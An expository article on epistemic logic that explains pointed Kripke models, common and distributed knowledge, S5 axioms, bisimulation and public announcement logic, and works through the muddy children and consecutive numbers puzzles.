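# Pointed Kripke models of what agents know about each other's knowledge

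## What is a pointed Kripke model?

A pointed Kripke model is a mathematical structure that describes what each member of a group knows about some set of facts and about what the other members know. It consists of a set of possible worlds, one of which represents the actual world, and a relation for each agent that specifies which worlds the agent cannot rule out at each world. An agent knows a statement if it is true at every world she cannot rule out. Because the relations describe every agent's uncertainty at each possible world, the model also determines whether Ann knows that Bob knows something, whether Bob knows that she knows it, and so on to any depth. Computer scientists use such models to analyse networks in which each machine has information about only part of the network, and philosophers use them to argue about the general nature of knowledge. Economists use closely related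 models.

Most people struggle to follow ordinary sentences about what agents know about each other's knowledge. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) gives an example from Watergate: can Dean tell if Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows who was behind the burglary? A Kripke model replaces the nested sentence with a diagram and a rule for reading it.

### Origins

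Formal work on the logic of knowledge goes back at least to Georg Henrik von Wright in the early 1950s. Jaakko Hintikka wrote the first book on it, *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), and analysed knowledge as truth in all the possibilities that an agent's information leaves open. The idea of possible worlds came from the logic of necessity and possibility, where Rudolf Carnap suggested it in the 1940s. Several logicians, including Hintikka and Saul Kripke, then developed it independently. The models are named after Kripke because they reached their present form in a paper he published in 1963.

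Philosophers at first mostly considered one agent at a time. The interest in groups owes much to David Lewis, whose *Convention* (1969) dealt with rules such as stopping at a red light. For a driver to be safe, everyone must know the rule, she must know that the others know it, and they must know that she does. Lewis concluded that a convention requires common knowledge, in which everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. The sociologist Morris Friedell independently arrived at the same notion in 1969. Robert Aumann brought it into economics in 1976 with his own formalism, which turns out to be a Kripke model in different notation.

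### Worlds, links and truth

A coin lies in a closed box. Ann had a chance to look at it while Bob was out of the room. Bob has not seen the coin and cannot tell whether Ann looked, but Ann knows whether she did. The coin may show heads or tails, and Ann may or may not have looked, so the model needs four worlds.

| World | Coin | Ann | Worlds Ann cannot rule out there | Worlds Bob cannot rule out there |
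|---|---|---|---|---|
| HL | heads | looked | HL | all four |
| HN | heads | did not look | HN, TN | all four |
| TL | tails | looked | TL | all four |
| TN | tails | did not look | HN, TN | all four |

The last two columns list the links. Each agent's links form an accessibility relation, which connects each world to every world the agent cannot rule out in that world. If Ann looked and saw heads, her only link from HL goes back to HL. If she did not look, she cannot tell HN from TN.

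Formally, a Kripke model M has a non-empty set W of worlds, a relation R_i on W for each agent i, and a valuation V that fixes which basic facts are true at which worlds. The coin model needs only one basic fact, h, for "the coin lies heads up", which is true at HL and HN. A pointed Kripke model is a pair (M, w), where w is the world marked as actual. More complicated statements get their truth values from simpler ones. Writing "M, w ⊨ p" for "p is true at world w of M", the clauses are:

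- M, w ⊨ not p exactly when p is not true at w.
- M, w ⊨ p and q exactly when both p and q are true at w.
- M, w ⊨ K_i p exactly when p is true at every world v to which agent i has a link from w.

We can define "or" and "if … then" using "not" and "and". Only the third clause is specific to knowledge, and we can apply it repeatedly because p may itself contain a K.

Suppose the coin lies heads up and Ann looked, so HL is the actual world. K_a means "Ann knows" and K_b means "Bob knows", so K_a h means that Ann knows the coin lies heads up. K_a h is true at HL because Ann's only link from HL leads back to HL, where h is true.

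To evaluate "Bob does not know whether Ann knows", let k stand for "K_a h or K_a not h", which means that Ann knows which side is up. k is true at HL, where K_a h is true, and at TL, where K_a not h is true. It is false at HN and TN, because Ann has links from each of them to both a heads world and a tails world. Bob's links from HL lead to all four worlds, so he knows neither k nor its negation, and the statement is true at HL. It is also true at the other three worlds, because Bob has the same links from every world.

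The last statement, "Ann knows that Bob does not know whether she knows", requires the previous statement to hold at every world that Ann cannot rule out. At HL, the only such world is HL itself, and the previous statement holds there. If Ann had not looked, she could not have ruled out HN or TN, but the previous statement holds at both, so she would still know that Bob does not know whether she knows.

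To check whether a statement is true, we start with its innermost part, note the worlds where that part is true, and work outwards. A computer can do the same, and van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015) show in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* that the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the length of the statement times the size of the model. But the model can be very large, because n independent yes-or-no facts can require 2^n worlds.

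The single basic fact h, about the coin, is true at both HL and HN, but Ann knows h only at HL. The two worlds differ only in her links, and the model needs both to represent Bob's uncertainty about what she knows. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues have a similar case in which Bob is running late for a job interview with Alice. He leaves a message asking a friend, Carol, to warn her, but Carol does not hear it in time. Their model has two worlds in which Alice is punctual and Bob is late. Alice knows that he is late in one of them but not in the other, and Bob cannot tell which is actual.

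The same two worlds show why a model needs a point. K_a h is true at HL and false at HN, though the model's worlds, links and facts are the same in both cases. Without a marked world, one can ask only which statements hold at all worlds, or at some. Alexandru Baltag and Bryan Renne (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, describe the point as the state of affairs that the modellers assume to be actual. Bob has no access to this assumption, and what he knows is the same whichever of the two worlds is marked.

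The model must also keep the worlds that Ann has ruled out. At HL, Ann knows that TN is not the case, but Bob does not. If TN were removed, the model would lose part of what Ann knows about Bob.

### What a group knows

"Everyone knows p", written E p, means that K_i p holds for each agent i in the group. E p can be true while E E p, "everyone knows that everyone knows p", is false. In a variant of the story, Ann and Bob have each looked into the box while the other was away, and neither can tell whether the other did. The model then needs eight worlds, one for each combination of which side the coin shows, whether Ann looked and whether Bob looked. At the actual world the coin shows heads and both have looked, so both know h and E h is true. But Ann cannot rule out the world in which Bob never looked, and at that world Bob cannot rule out tails. So Ann does not know that Bob knows h, and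 E E h is false.

E^1 p means E p, E^2 p means E E p, and so on. Common knowledge of p, written C p, holds when E^k p is true for every k ≥ 1. Nobody could check these infinitely many conditions one at a time, but an equivalent definition uses the links between worlds instead. E^k p is true at w exactly when p is true at every world reachable from w in k steps, where each step may follow the link of any agent in the group. Hence C p is true at w exactly when p is true at every world reachable from w in one or more steps. On a finite diagram, one can check this by tracing the links.

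In the four-world model, Bob's links connect every world to every world, so the common knowledge of Ann and Bob consists of what is true at all four worlds. It is common knowledge that Bob does not know which side is up or whether Ann knows. At HL, Ann knows which side is up, but this is not common knowledge, because one link leads from HL to HN, where she does not know.

A third definition treats common knowledge as a fixed point. C p satisfies the equivalence

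C p ↔ E(p and C p),

which means that p is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both that p is true and that it is common knowledge. On its own the equivalence does not pin C p down. If X stands in for C p, a flat contradiction also solves the equation "X ↔ E(p and X)", since nobody can know a contradiction and both sides come out false. C p is the weakest solution, the one that every other solution implies, and this follows from what Fagin and colleagues call the Induction Rule: if, throughout a model, q implies that everyone knows both p and q, then q implies C p.

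To see the rule in a concrete case, let q be "the box stands open between Ann and Bob, heads up, and each sees the other looking at it". Whenever q is true, both know q and both know h. So every link from a q-world leads to a q-world where h is true, and no chain of links starting there reaches tails. The opening chapter of the same book, *Introduction and Overview*, concludes that people gain common knowledge all at once, by being in a public situation like this one, rather than one level at a time, which would arguably take for ever.

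Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that C cannot be defined using only "not", "and" and the individual K's. They take two rows of n + 1 worlds, in which the links between neighbouring worlds alternate between one agent and the other. In the first row p is false at every world, and in the second it is true only at the far end. At the near end, "not p" is therefore common knowledge in the first row but not in the second. Yet a formula with fewer than n nested K's has the same truth value at the near end of both rows, because evaluating it never reaches the last world. Any formula has a fixed number of nested K's, so it cannot distinguish the two rows if they are long enough, and therefore cannot express that "not p" is common knowledge.

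At the opposite extreme is distributed knowledge, written D p, which is what the agents would know if they pooled their information. In another example from the same chapter, Alice and Betty each have a daughter, who may be at the playground or at the library. Each girl has promised to ring her own mother if she is at the playground without the other. Neither mother's phone has rung, so Alice can rule out the world in which her daughter is alone at the playground, and Betty can rule out the corresponding world for hers. Neither mother can tell on her own whether the girls are together, but they would both know if they told each other what they have ruled out, because only two worlds would remain, with both girls at the playground or both at the library.

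In the diagram, pooling means keeping a link only where every agent in the group has it. D p is true at w when p is true at all the worlds that these shared links reach from w. *Learning What Others Know* (2021) uses "resolve" for the step in which agents share all their information, turning distributed knowledge into common knowledge. This works for a plain fact, such as where the girls are, but not for "the girls are together and Alice does not know it", which becomes false as soon as Alice learns that they are together.

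### The axioms of S5, and belief that may be false

In the coin model, Ann's and Bob's links each divide the worlds into groups, with links between all members of a group and none between groups. Each agent's links therefore form an equivalence relation. Fagin and colleagues point out that this happens whenever links depend only on an agent's information. For example, if Ann cannot rule out v at w because she has seen the same things in both, she cannot rule out w at v either. The logic of knowledge for such links is called S5. Each of its characteristic axioms matches a property of the links, and the table adds two related principles.

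| Axiom | Formula | Property of agent i's links |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (T) | K_i p → p | reflexive: every world has a link to itself |
| Positive introspection (4) | K_i p → K_i K_i p | transitive: where two links lead in succession, one link leads directly |
| Negative introspection (5) | not K_i p → K_i not K_i p | Euclidean: any two worlds that one world has links to have links to each other |
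| Symmetry (B) | p → K_i not K_i not p | symmetric: every link runs both ways |
| Consistency (D) | not K_i (p and not p) | serial: every world has at least one link |

The reasoning behind the third row is typical. If Ann does not know p at w, then she has a link from w to some world u where p is false. For any world v that she has a link to from w, the Euclidean property provides a link from v to u, so she does not know p at v either. Since this holds at every world she cannot rule out at w, she knows at w that she does not know p.

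S5 takes T, 4 and 5 as axioms, and B and D follow from them. Axiom 4 is also redundant, though logicians usually list it. S5 also contains two principles that hold regardless of how the links run. If agents know an implication and its premise, they also know its conclusion, and they know every statement that is true at all worlds of all models. These principles make the agents perfect logicians, which real reasoners are not. With them, S5 is complete, meaning that every formula about individual knowledge that is true at every world of every model with equivalence relations can be proved from the axioms. Adding the fixed-point equivalence and the Induction Rule gives completeness for common knowledge as well.

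In S5 with a single agent, every formula with nested K's is equivalent to one without nesting, because knowing that one knows is equivalent to knowing. With two agents this no longer holds, and statements such as K_a K_b p and K_a K_b K_a p are not equivalent.

Unlike knowledge, belief can be wrong. Suppose Bob is convinced that Ann would never peek. From every world, his links now run only to HN and TN. At the actual world HL, he mistakenly believes that Ann does not know which side is up. HL has no Bob-link to itself, so T fails for him. His links are still serial, transitive and Euclidean, which gives the standard logic of belief, KD45, named after its axioms (K is the principle about implications). Bob's beliefs never contradict one another, and he is right about what he does and does not believe.

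He also believes that he is not mistaken. HN and TN do have Bob-links to themselves, so at every world he considers possible, whatever he believes is true. As the lecture notes *Epistemic Logic* point out, someone who falsely believes p does not know p but will usually think he does, so he does not know that he does not know it. This conflicts with axiom 5 of S5 and is one reason many philosophers reject that axiom for knowledge.

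### When two models amount to the same thing

The coin story can have more than one correct model. Since neither Ann nor Bob can see out of the window, someone could split each of the four worlds into a rainy one and a dry one, making eight worlds. If the language has no word for the weather, the same statements about the coin and about who knows what are true in both models.

Bisimulation makes this kind of sameness precise. A bisimulation between models M and M′ is a way of pairing worlds of M with worlds of M′ so that, for every pair (w, w′):

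- the same basic facts are true at w and w′;
- if an agent has a link from w to v, she has a link from w′ to some v′ that is paired with v;
- if an agent has a link from w′ to v′, she has a link from w to some v that is paired with v′.

Two pointed models are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs their marked worlds. In the rainy version, a bisimulation pairs HL with both rainy HL and dry HL, and pairs each of the other worlds with its rainy and dry copies.

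Bisimilar pointed models agree on every formula built from the facts with "not", "and", K_i and C. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. The first condition covers basic facts, and "not" and "and" preserve agreement. If K_i p fails at w, then w has a link to some v where p is false. The second condition supplies a partner v′ where p is also false, so K_i p fails at w′. The third condition gives the reverse direction. For C, the proof repeats this matching along a chain of links. *Common Belief Revisited* (2026) states the result for any modal language with this kind of semantics.

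In finite models the converse is also true, so two worlds are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas. To see why, suppose the pairing of worlds that satisfy the same formulas were not a bisimulation. Then, for some pair (w, w′), an agent would have a link from w to a world v that differs on some formula from each world v′ she has a link to from w′ (or the same with w and w′ exchanged). For each of these finitely many v′, choose a formula that is true at v and false at v′, and join the chosen formulas with "and". The agent can rule out the resulting statement at w′ but not at w, which contradicts the assumption that w and w′ satisfy the same formulas. With infinitely many links, there may be no finite formula that is true at v and false at every v′, and the converse can fail.

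No two worlds in the four-world model are bisimilar by this test, so the model cannot be made smaller. For example, HL and HN match on the facts, but Ann has a link from HN to a tails world and none from HL.

Bisimulation also explains an oddity about the table of axioms. Fagin and colleagues give a model with one agent and two worlds, s and t, where p is true at both. The agent has a link from s to t and one from t to itself, but none from s to itself. Every instance of the truth axiom still holds, because s and t are bisimilar, so the agent's only link from s leads to a world where exactly the same formulas are true. If p were false at s, the axiom would fail there. The match between axioms and links therefore holds only when we consider every way of assigning facts to the worlds.

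Bisimulation does not preserve distributed knowledge, as van Ditmarsch and colleagues show with a pair of models. A similar pair can be built for a coin. The first model has two worlds, heads and tails, which neither agent can tell apart. The second has four worlds in a ring: heads, tails, heads, tails. Ann cannot tell the first from the second or the third from the fourth, and Bob cannot tell the second from the third or the fourth from the first. At every world of both models, each agent considers one heads world and one tails world possible, so the models are bisimilar. But at a heads world of the ring, that world is the only one both Ann and Bob consider possible, so D h is true there, while in the first model it is false.

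In the ring, Ann could say nothing in the language to Bob that would settle the matter, because each of them knows exactly the same statements as in the first model. So "what they would know if they pooled their information" is a slightly loose description of D, unless the agents can somehow share more than they can put into words. Some logicians therefore interpret D only in models that contain no two bisimilar worlds.

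### Aumann's partitions

Economists usually use the same ideas without formulas. In Aumann's approach, a statement is an event, the set of worlds where it is true. "Heads" is the set {HL, HN}. "And" becomes the overlap of two sets, and "not" becomes everything outside a set. Instead of links, each agent has a partition, which divides the worlds into non-overlapping cells. Ann's cells are {HL}, {TL} and {HN, TN}, and Bob has a single cell containing all four worlds. An agent knows an event at w if the agent's cell containing w lies wholly inside the event. {HL} is the only one of Ann's cells inside {HL, HN}, so the event "Ann knows heads" is {HL}, which agrees with the truth clause for K_a h.

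This agreement holds in general, because every equivalence relation splits the worlds into cells, and linking all worlds in the same cell of a partition gives an equivalence relation. Fagin and colleagues show that the translation preserves individual, common and distributed knowledge. An economist's structure lacks only a list of named basic facts, and in practice events such as "Alice wins the game" serve as those facts.

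Partitions give compact definitions of group knowledge. Common knowledge uses the finest partition that never splits any agent's cell. An event is common knowledge at w if it contains all of w's cell in that partition, so one set comparison replaces the infinite list of E^k's. Distributed knowledge uses the partition that separates two worlds whenever any agent's partition does. In the coin story, the first partition is Bob's and the second is Ann's, so their common knowledge is exactly what Bob knows, and pooling their information would teach Ann nothing.

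The equivalence covers only models in which each agent's links form an equivalence relation. If Bob wrongly believes that Ann has not looked, the worlds he considers possible at HL are HN and TN. A partition cannot represent this, because it would include HL among the worlds he considers possible at HL.

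## How do the muddy children find out that they are muddy?

The coin models describe what Ann and Bob know at a single moment. In the muddy children puzzle, knowledge changes as people speak or stay silent. A group of children have been playing outside, and some of them have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if she is muddy. Each time, all the children who know say so at the same time, and the rest stay silent. The children are truthful and reason perfectly, and all of this is common knowledge among them.

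If k children are muddy, nobody speaks up at the first k − 1 questions, and all the muddy children speak up at question k. When two or more are muddy, every child can see mud before the father says anything, so he tells them only what each already knows. Yet without his statement, they would never find out that they are muddy.

### Three children, two of them muddy

In this example, Ann and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean. Three digits represent each world, one each for Ann, Bob and Carol in that order, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean. There are eight worlds, and the actual one is 110. Each child is uncertain only about their own forehead, so their links connect worlds with the same digits for the other two children. From 110, Ann has a link to 010, Bob to 100 and Carol to 111. Each child also has a link from every world to itself.

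Fagin and colleagues point out that this model is a cube. Each corner is a world, and moving along an edge changes one digit. The four edges in one direction are Ann's links, the four in another are Bob's, and the remaining four are Carol's. With n children, the model is an n-dimensional cube with 2^n corners. The cube does not represent whether the children can see or hear, because it assumes this is common knowledge, which the story may or may not justify.

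The father's statement, p, is false only at 000. It is common knowledge that everyone hears and accepts it, so we delete 000, leaving seven worlds. This removes a link at each of the three worlds next to 000. At 100, for example, Ann could not previously rule out 000, but now she knows that she is muddy. The actual world, 110, is two steps from 000, so no child loses a link there. Ann still cannot rule out 010, so she does not know whether she is muddy, and Bob and Carol do not know whether they are muddy either.

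Nobody speaks up at the first question. This silence rules out 100, 010 and 001, because at each of those worlds the one muddy child would have known and said so. Only 110, 101, 011 and 111 remain. At 110, Ann has lost her link to 010 and Bob has lost his link to 100, so both now know that they are muddy. Carol still cannot tell 110 from 111.

At the second question, Ann and Bob speak up and Carol does not. Ann and Carol would have spoken up at 101, Bob and Carol at 011, and nobody at 111. Only 110 remains, so Carol learns that she is clean.

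| Stage | Worlds left | Ann cannot rule out | Bob cannot rule out | Carol cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | all eight | 110, 010 | 110, 100 | 110, 111 |
| After his statement | all except 000 | 110, 010 | 110, 100 | 110, 111 |
| After the first silence | 110, 101, 011, 111 | 110 | 110 | 110, 111 |
| After Ann and Bob answer | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

The last three columns are the same in the first two rows, so the father's statement does not change what any child knows about who is muddy. It changes only what the children know about each other's knowledge.

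The worked solution in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solutions to Cheryl’s Birthday, Muddy Children, and Sum and Least Common Multiple* uses less of the second answer: only that some child knows. This deletes 111 and leaves 110, 101 and 011, with no links between them. The children's knowledge at 110 is the same either way, and the two pointed models are bisimilar, because no chain of links leads from 110 to the other two worlds. For the same reason, one could keep 000 in the model after the father speaks and cut its links to the other worlds. Fagin and colleagues consider this the more accurate description.

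### The proof for any number of children

If Ann is the only muddy child, she sees no mud, so she learns from the father's statement that she is muddy and answers at the first question. If Ann and Bob are both muddy, Ann reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have answered at the first question. He did not, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way about Ann. If Carol is muddy as well, Ann applies the two-child case to Bob and Carol. If Ann were clean, they would both answer at the second question, so when they stay silent she knows that she is muddy.

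For the general case, we can prove by induction that after the father's statement and m questions met with silence, the worlds left are exactly those with at least m + 1 muddy children. This holds for m = 0 because the father's statement removes only the world with no muddy children. Now suppose it holds for some m, and consider the next question.

- At a world with exactly m + 1 muddy children, each muddy child's only alternative is the world where she is clean and the others are as she sees them. That world has m muddy children, so it has already gone. She knows that she is muddy and says so.
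- At a world with more than m + 1 muddy children, changing any one child's forehead still leaves at least m + 1 muddy. Every child's alternative is therefore still in the model, and nobody speaks.

Another silence therefore deletes exactly the worlds with m + 1 muddy children, which proves the claim for m + 1.

If k children are muddy, everyone is silent at the first k − 1 questions, and the muddy children all answer at question k. The clean children cannot yet rule out that there are k + 1 muddy children. As van Ditmarsch (2026) points out in *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, they answer one question later, because the muddy children's answer has shown them how many children are muddy. Many accounts omit this last round, which does not happen if the father asks the children only to say when they know *that* they are muddy.

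The proof also shows what the children learn each time nobody answers. After the father asks once and nobody answers, the children are in the same position as if he had said at the start that at least two of them were muddy.

### What does the father add?

Suppose the father asks his questions without making the statement first. In the full cube, every child has a link from every world to one where her own forehead is different. "Nobody knows whether she is muddy" is therefore true at all eight worlds, so the children's silence deletes none of them. The model stays the same after every question, and the children never find out whether they are muddy, however many of them are.

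When Ann and Bob are muddy, everyone knows p from the start. Ann sees Bob's mud, Bob sees Ann's, and Carol sees both, so E p is true at 110. But E E p is false there, because Ann has a link from 110 to 010, and Bob has a link from 010 to 000, where p is false. Ann cannot rule out that she is clean, and if she were, Bob would see two clean foreheads and could not rule out that all three were clean. So Ann does not know that Bob knows p. Without that knowledge, she can learn nothing from his silence at the first question, because he might have stayed silent even if he saw no mud.

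With three muddy children, Ann does know that Bob knows p, because she sees that Bob can see Carol's muddy forehead. The chain to a world without mud now has three steps, from 111 to 011 by Ann's link, then to 001 by Bob's and to 000 by Carol's. Ann considers it possible that Bob considers it possible that Carol sees no mud.

Each step along a link changes at most one digit. Starting from a world with k muddy children, k − 1 steps always lead to a world where someone is still muddy, but k steps can lead to the world where everyone is clean. So before the father speaks, E^(k−1) p is true and E^k p is false. His statement removes the all-clean world, so p is true in every remaining world and becomes common knowledge.

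The father's statement has this effect only because he makes it in public. Fagin and colleagues imagine that he instead takes each child aside, without the others noticing, and tells her that at least one of them is muddy. Every child then hears the statement, but Ann still does not know that Bob has heard it. Next, they imagine that each child has secretly hidden a microphone on every other child, so everyone knows that everyone has heard the father. It is still not common knowledge that at least one child is muddy, because the children do not know about each other's microphones.

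If only Ann and Bob are muddy, the microphones are enough to solve the puzzle. Ann knows that Bob has heard the father, so she knows that Bob would have answered the first question if she were clean. If Carol is muddy too, the microphones are not enough, because Ann does not know that Bob knows that Carol has heard. More generally, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) observe in *Common knowledge revisited* that k muddy children need only E^k p, not common knowledge, to work out that they are muddy.

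To see why, suppose E^k p is true and Ann is one of the k muddy children. At every world she cannot rule out, E^(k−1) p is true. This includes the world where she is clean and k − 1 others are muddy. Repeating the step for each of the other muddy children except one leads to a world with a single muddy child who knows p, and she would answer at the first question. The induction starts from that child and never needs more than k levels of knowledge. (In the coordinated attack problem, by contrast, two generals who want to attack together need full common knowledge.)

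The children also need to know what the others know about each other. If Ann, Bob and Carol are all muddy and Ann thinks that Bob might doubt Carol's hearing, Ann cannot work out at the third question that she is muddy, even if Carol heard everything and Bob knows it. Fagin and colleagues say that k muddy children need k − 1 levels of "everyone knows" for the assumption that the children see, hear, reason well and tell the truth. Children who could follow only a few such levels might fail even when few of them are muddy.

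A more informative statement from the father can be less useful. One of van Ditmarsch's examples starts with the six worlds that would remain if the father said that Bob or Carol was muddy, which are all except 000 and 100. At 110, Bob sees that Carol is clean and knows at once that he is muddy. But Ann never learns whether she is muddy, because Bob and Carol give the same answers either way. The weaker statement that somebody is muddy makes their answers depend on whether Ann is. With three children, any statement that deletes just one of the eight worlds eventually lets all of them find out whether they are muddy.

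### Public announcement logic

Plaza (1989), in *Logics of Public Communications*, turned the deletion of worlds into a logic, with the muddy children as one of his first examples. For a model M and a formula q, let M|q be the model that keeps only the worlds where q is true, along with the links between them and the facts at each. The notation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) for "after the public announcement of q, r is true" is [q!]r, and its truth clause is:

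M, w ⊨ [q!]r exactly when q is false at w, or M|q, w ⊨ r.

If q is false at w, nobody can truthfully announce it, and the formula counts as true by default. Otherwise, we delete the worlds where q is false and check whether r is true at w in the remaining model. When an agent rather than an all-knowing outsider announces q, Plaza deletes the worlds where that agent does not know q, because an honest speaker says only what she knows.

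The central law of the logic concerns what an agent knows after an announcement:

[q!]K_i r ↔ (q → K_i [q!]r).

If q is true, agent i will know r after q is announced exactly when she already knows [q!]r, which means that r would be true after the announcement. This is because the announcement leaves her with links only to worlds where q was true. [q!]r is true at each of these worlds exactly when r is true there afterwards, and it is automatically true at the worlds that the announcement removes.

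For an example, take 100, where Ann is the only muddy child, and let m stand for "Ann is muddy". The claim that the father's statement lets her know this is [p!]K_a m. By the law, it is equivalent to p → K_a [p!]m. An announcement cannot change a plain fact such as m, so [p!]m is equivalent to p → m, and the whole claim becomes

p → K_a (p → m).

This formula no longer mentions announcements. It is true at 100 because Ann sees two clean foreheads and so knows, before her father speaks, that if anyone is muddy, she is. Similar laws handle "not" and "and". Applying these laws repeatedly turns any formula about individual knowledge and announcements into an equivalent one without announcements, so the completeness of S5 carries over to the logic with announcements. This no longer works if the language includes common knowledge, because some formulas then have no equivalent without announcements.

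In Plaza's version of the puzzle, the children speak in turn. After the father's statement, the first child says that she does not know whether she is muddy, the second says the same, and the third says that she does know. Plaza checks at which of the eight worlds this conversation could take place, without marking one of them as actual. The first child's statement deletes 100, where she would have known. The second child's statement deletes 010 and 110 for the same reason. The third child is muddy in all four remaining worlds, so she knows that she is muddy. Nobody can tell from the conversation alone whether the first two are.

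If all links are equivalence relations, they remain so after an announcement, because deleting worlds cannot break reflexivity, symmetry or transitivity. Models of belief are less robust. In the version of the coin story where Bob wrongly believes that Ann has not looked, announcing that Ann knows which side is up deletes every world he considers possible. Bob then has no links, so by the truth clause he believes everything, including contradictions.

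The logic also assumes that announcements are true. Van Ditmarsch describes what can go wrong if they are not. Suppose only Ann is muddy, but she mistakenly stays silent at the first question. Her silence deletes the actual world from the model, and Bob and Carol conclude that more than one child is muddy. Each sees mud only on Ann, so each wrongly believes that he or she is muddy too.

### True statements that become false

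Truthfully announcing a plain fact, such as that the coin lies heads up, makes it common knowledge. But a true statement about what someone knows can become false when it is announced, and then nobody can know it, even if everyone heard and accepted it. Suppose someone truthfully tells Bob, "The coin lies heads up and you do not know it," or in symbols, h and not K_b h. The announcement deletes every tails world, so Bob now knows that the coin lies heads up. This makes the second half of the statement false, and therefore the whole statement.

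Logicians call statements of this form Moore sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Bob could not come to know this one in any other way either. He would have to know both h and that he does not know h, which is impossible because whatever he knows is true. He does learn from the announcement that the statement *was* true just before he heard it.

In an example from Plaza, the hearer learns a fact that the speaker does not state. Agent 1 says to agent 2, "I know that you do not know whether q." Plaza's model has three worlds, and agent 1 knows this only at the one where q is true. The statement therefore rules out the other two worlds, so agent 2 learns q and what agent 1 said is no longer true.

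In the muddy children puzzle, too, a true sentence can become false when it is made public. At 110, where only Ann and Bob are muddy, "Nobody knows whether she is muddy" is true after the father's statement, and the children make it public by staying silent. Ann and Bob then know that they are muddy, so the sentence becomes false. If all three children are muddy, the sentence stays true after the first silence and becomes false after the second. Repeating it can therefore give the children new information, because they evaluate it in a smaller model each time.

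A formula is *successful* if it is always true after someone truthfully announces it, and successful formulas become common knowledge when announced. Van Ditmarsch and Barteld Kooi showed in 2006 that a formula is successful if it uses only facts, negated facts, "and", "or", K_i and C. This result covers the father's statement, which amounts to "Ann is muddy or Bob is muddy or Carol is muddy". It doesn't cover Moore sentences or the children's silences, because their formulas have "not" in front of a K.

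### Hearing each answer, or only that nobody knows

In the solution above, the children notice who speaks up at each question. Some accounts, including the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia, assume they notice only whether anyone does. Van Ditmarsch (2025) compares the two formalisations, in a version where the children who know step forward instead of speaking, and was surprised to find that they differ. But with the usual seven worlds, the children find out the same things in the same number of rounds on either formalisation.

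The difference appears with other starting points, such as when the children have common knowledge that the actual world is 000, 100 or 110. Ann cannot tell 000 from 100, and Bob cannot tell 100 from 110. Carol knows that she is clean, because she is clean at all three worlds.

| World | Who knows whether they are muddy |
|---|---|
| 000 | Bob and Carol |
| 100 | Carol only |
| 110 | Ann and Carol |

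If the children see who steps forward, a single round identifies the world, since a different group steps forward in each world. At 100, for example, Ann sees that Bob did not step forward and learns that she is muddy, and Bob sees that Ann did not and learns that he is clean. In the second round everyone steps forward.

If the children learn only whether anyone knows, they make no progress, because Carol knows at all three worlds and hearing "somebody knows" rules none of them out, however often it is repeated. At world 100, Ann and Bob therefore remain uncertain forever. Similarly, at the five other worlds, the children all find out by the third round if they can see who steps forward, but otherwise some of their uncertainty can remain forever.

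Van Ditmarsch considers the formalisation with individual steps more faithful to what the children do. It is also safer for modellers, since the other formalisation gives the right result for the standard puzzle only because the questions begin with those particular seven worlds.

### Where the puzzle comes from

Nobody knows who invented the puzzle. The oldest possible source in van Ditmarsch's history is a footnote in an 1823 edition of Rabelais, which describes a French party game called "I pinch you without laughing". Each player pinches a neighbour's nose or chin, and anyone who laughs must give a forfeit. Two players have secretly blackened their fingers with burnt cork, and the people they smear laugh all the more because each thinks the company is laughing at the other. As in the puzzle, the players cannot see their own faces, but nobody in the footnote has to deduce anything, and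 van Ditmarsch admits that one has to read a good deal into it to find a puzzle there.

He searched dozens of puzzle books and Lewis Carroll's work but found nothing similar between the 1830s and the 1930s. In Japan, people call the puzzle Dirac's Riddle, after the physicist Paul Dirac, who reportedly told it on a visit in 1929. The evidence for this is indirect and includes a 1941 Japanese detective novel inspired by the riddle.

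The first clear statement of the puzzle that van Ditmarsch has found is in Maurice Kraitchik's *Mathematical Recreations* of 1942. Three Greek philosophers fall asleep under a tree, and a joker paints their faces black. They wake up and laugh at each other, until one realises that his own face must be black too. He reasons that if it were clean, the second philosopher would wonder what the third was laughing at. In 1953 the mathematician J. E. Littlewood told the same story about three ladies with dirty faces in a railway carriage, and extended it by induction to any number of ladies, all with dirty faces.

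In both versions only one person draws the conclusion. The other two could reason the same way, but the stories do not specify when they should stop laughing. The modern version removes this difficulty by repeating the question, which divides the reasoning into rounds in which everyone answers at once.

In George Gamow and Marvin Stern's *Puzzle-Math* (1958), forty wives in a larger population of married couples are unfaithful, and every man knows about all the unfaithful wives except his own. According to van Ditmarsch, this was the first version in which only some of the people have the property in question. Jon Barwise published a version with muddy children in 1981, and Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses used it in a 1984 paper on knowledge in computer networks. Fagin and colleagues took their wording almost unchanged from Barwise and built the first two chapters of their 1995 textbook around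 the puzzle, which became the standard example in the logic of knowledge.

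## How can saying "I don't know" solve other puzzles?

The muddy children learn nothing from each other's silence until their father has spoken. In other puzzles, statements delete worlds in the same way, but the models have different shapes, and some of these puzzles need no opening statement like the father's.

### Consecutive Numbers

A referee tells Ann and Bob that he has chosen two consecutive natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and will whisper one to each of them. He whispers 2 to Ann and 3 to Bob. Ann says that she does not know Bob's number, and Bob says that he does not know hers. Ann then says that she knows his number, and Bob says that he knows hers.

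We can write each world as a pair, with Ann's number first. Ann cannot tell apart two worlds with the same first number, and Bob cannot tell apart two worlds with the same second number. The worlds form two infinite chains:

- (0,1) –Bob– (2,1) –Ann– (2,3) –Bob– (4,3) –Ann– (4,5) …
- (1,0) –Ann– (1,2) –Bob– (3,2) –Ann– (3,4) –Bob– (5,4) …

| Statement | Worlds deleted | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
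| Ann does not know | (0,1) | (2,1), (2,3), (4,3) … and (1,0), (1,2), (3,2) … |
| Bob does not know | (2,1) and (1,0) | (2,3), (4,3), (4,5) … and (1,2), (3,2), (3,4) … |
| Ann knows | all except (2,3) and (1,2) | (2,3) and (1,2) |
| Bob knows | none | (2,3) and (1,2) |

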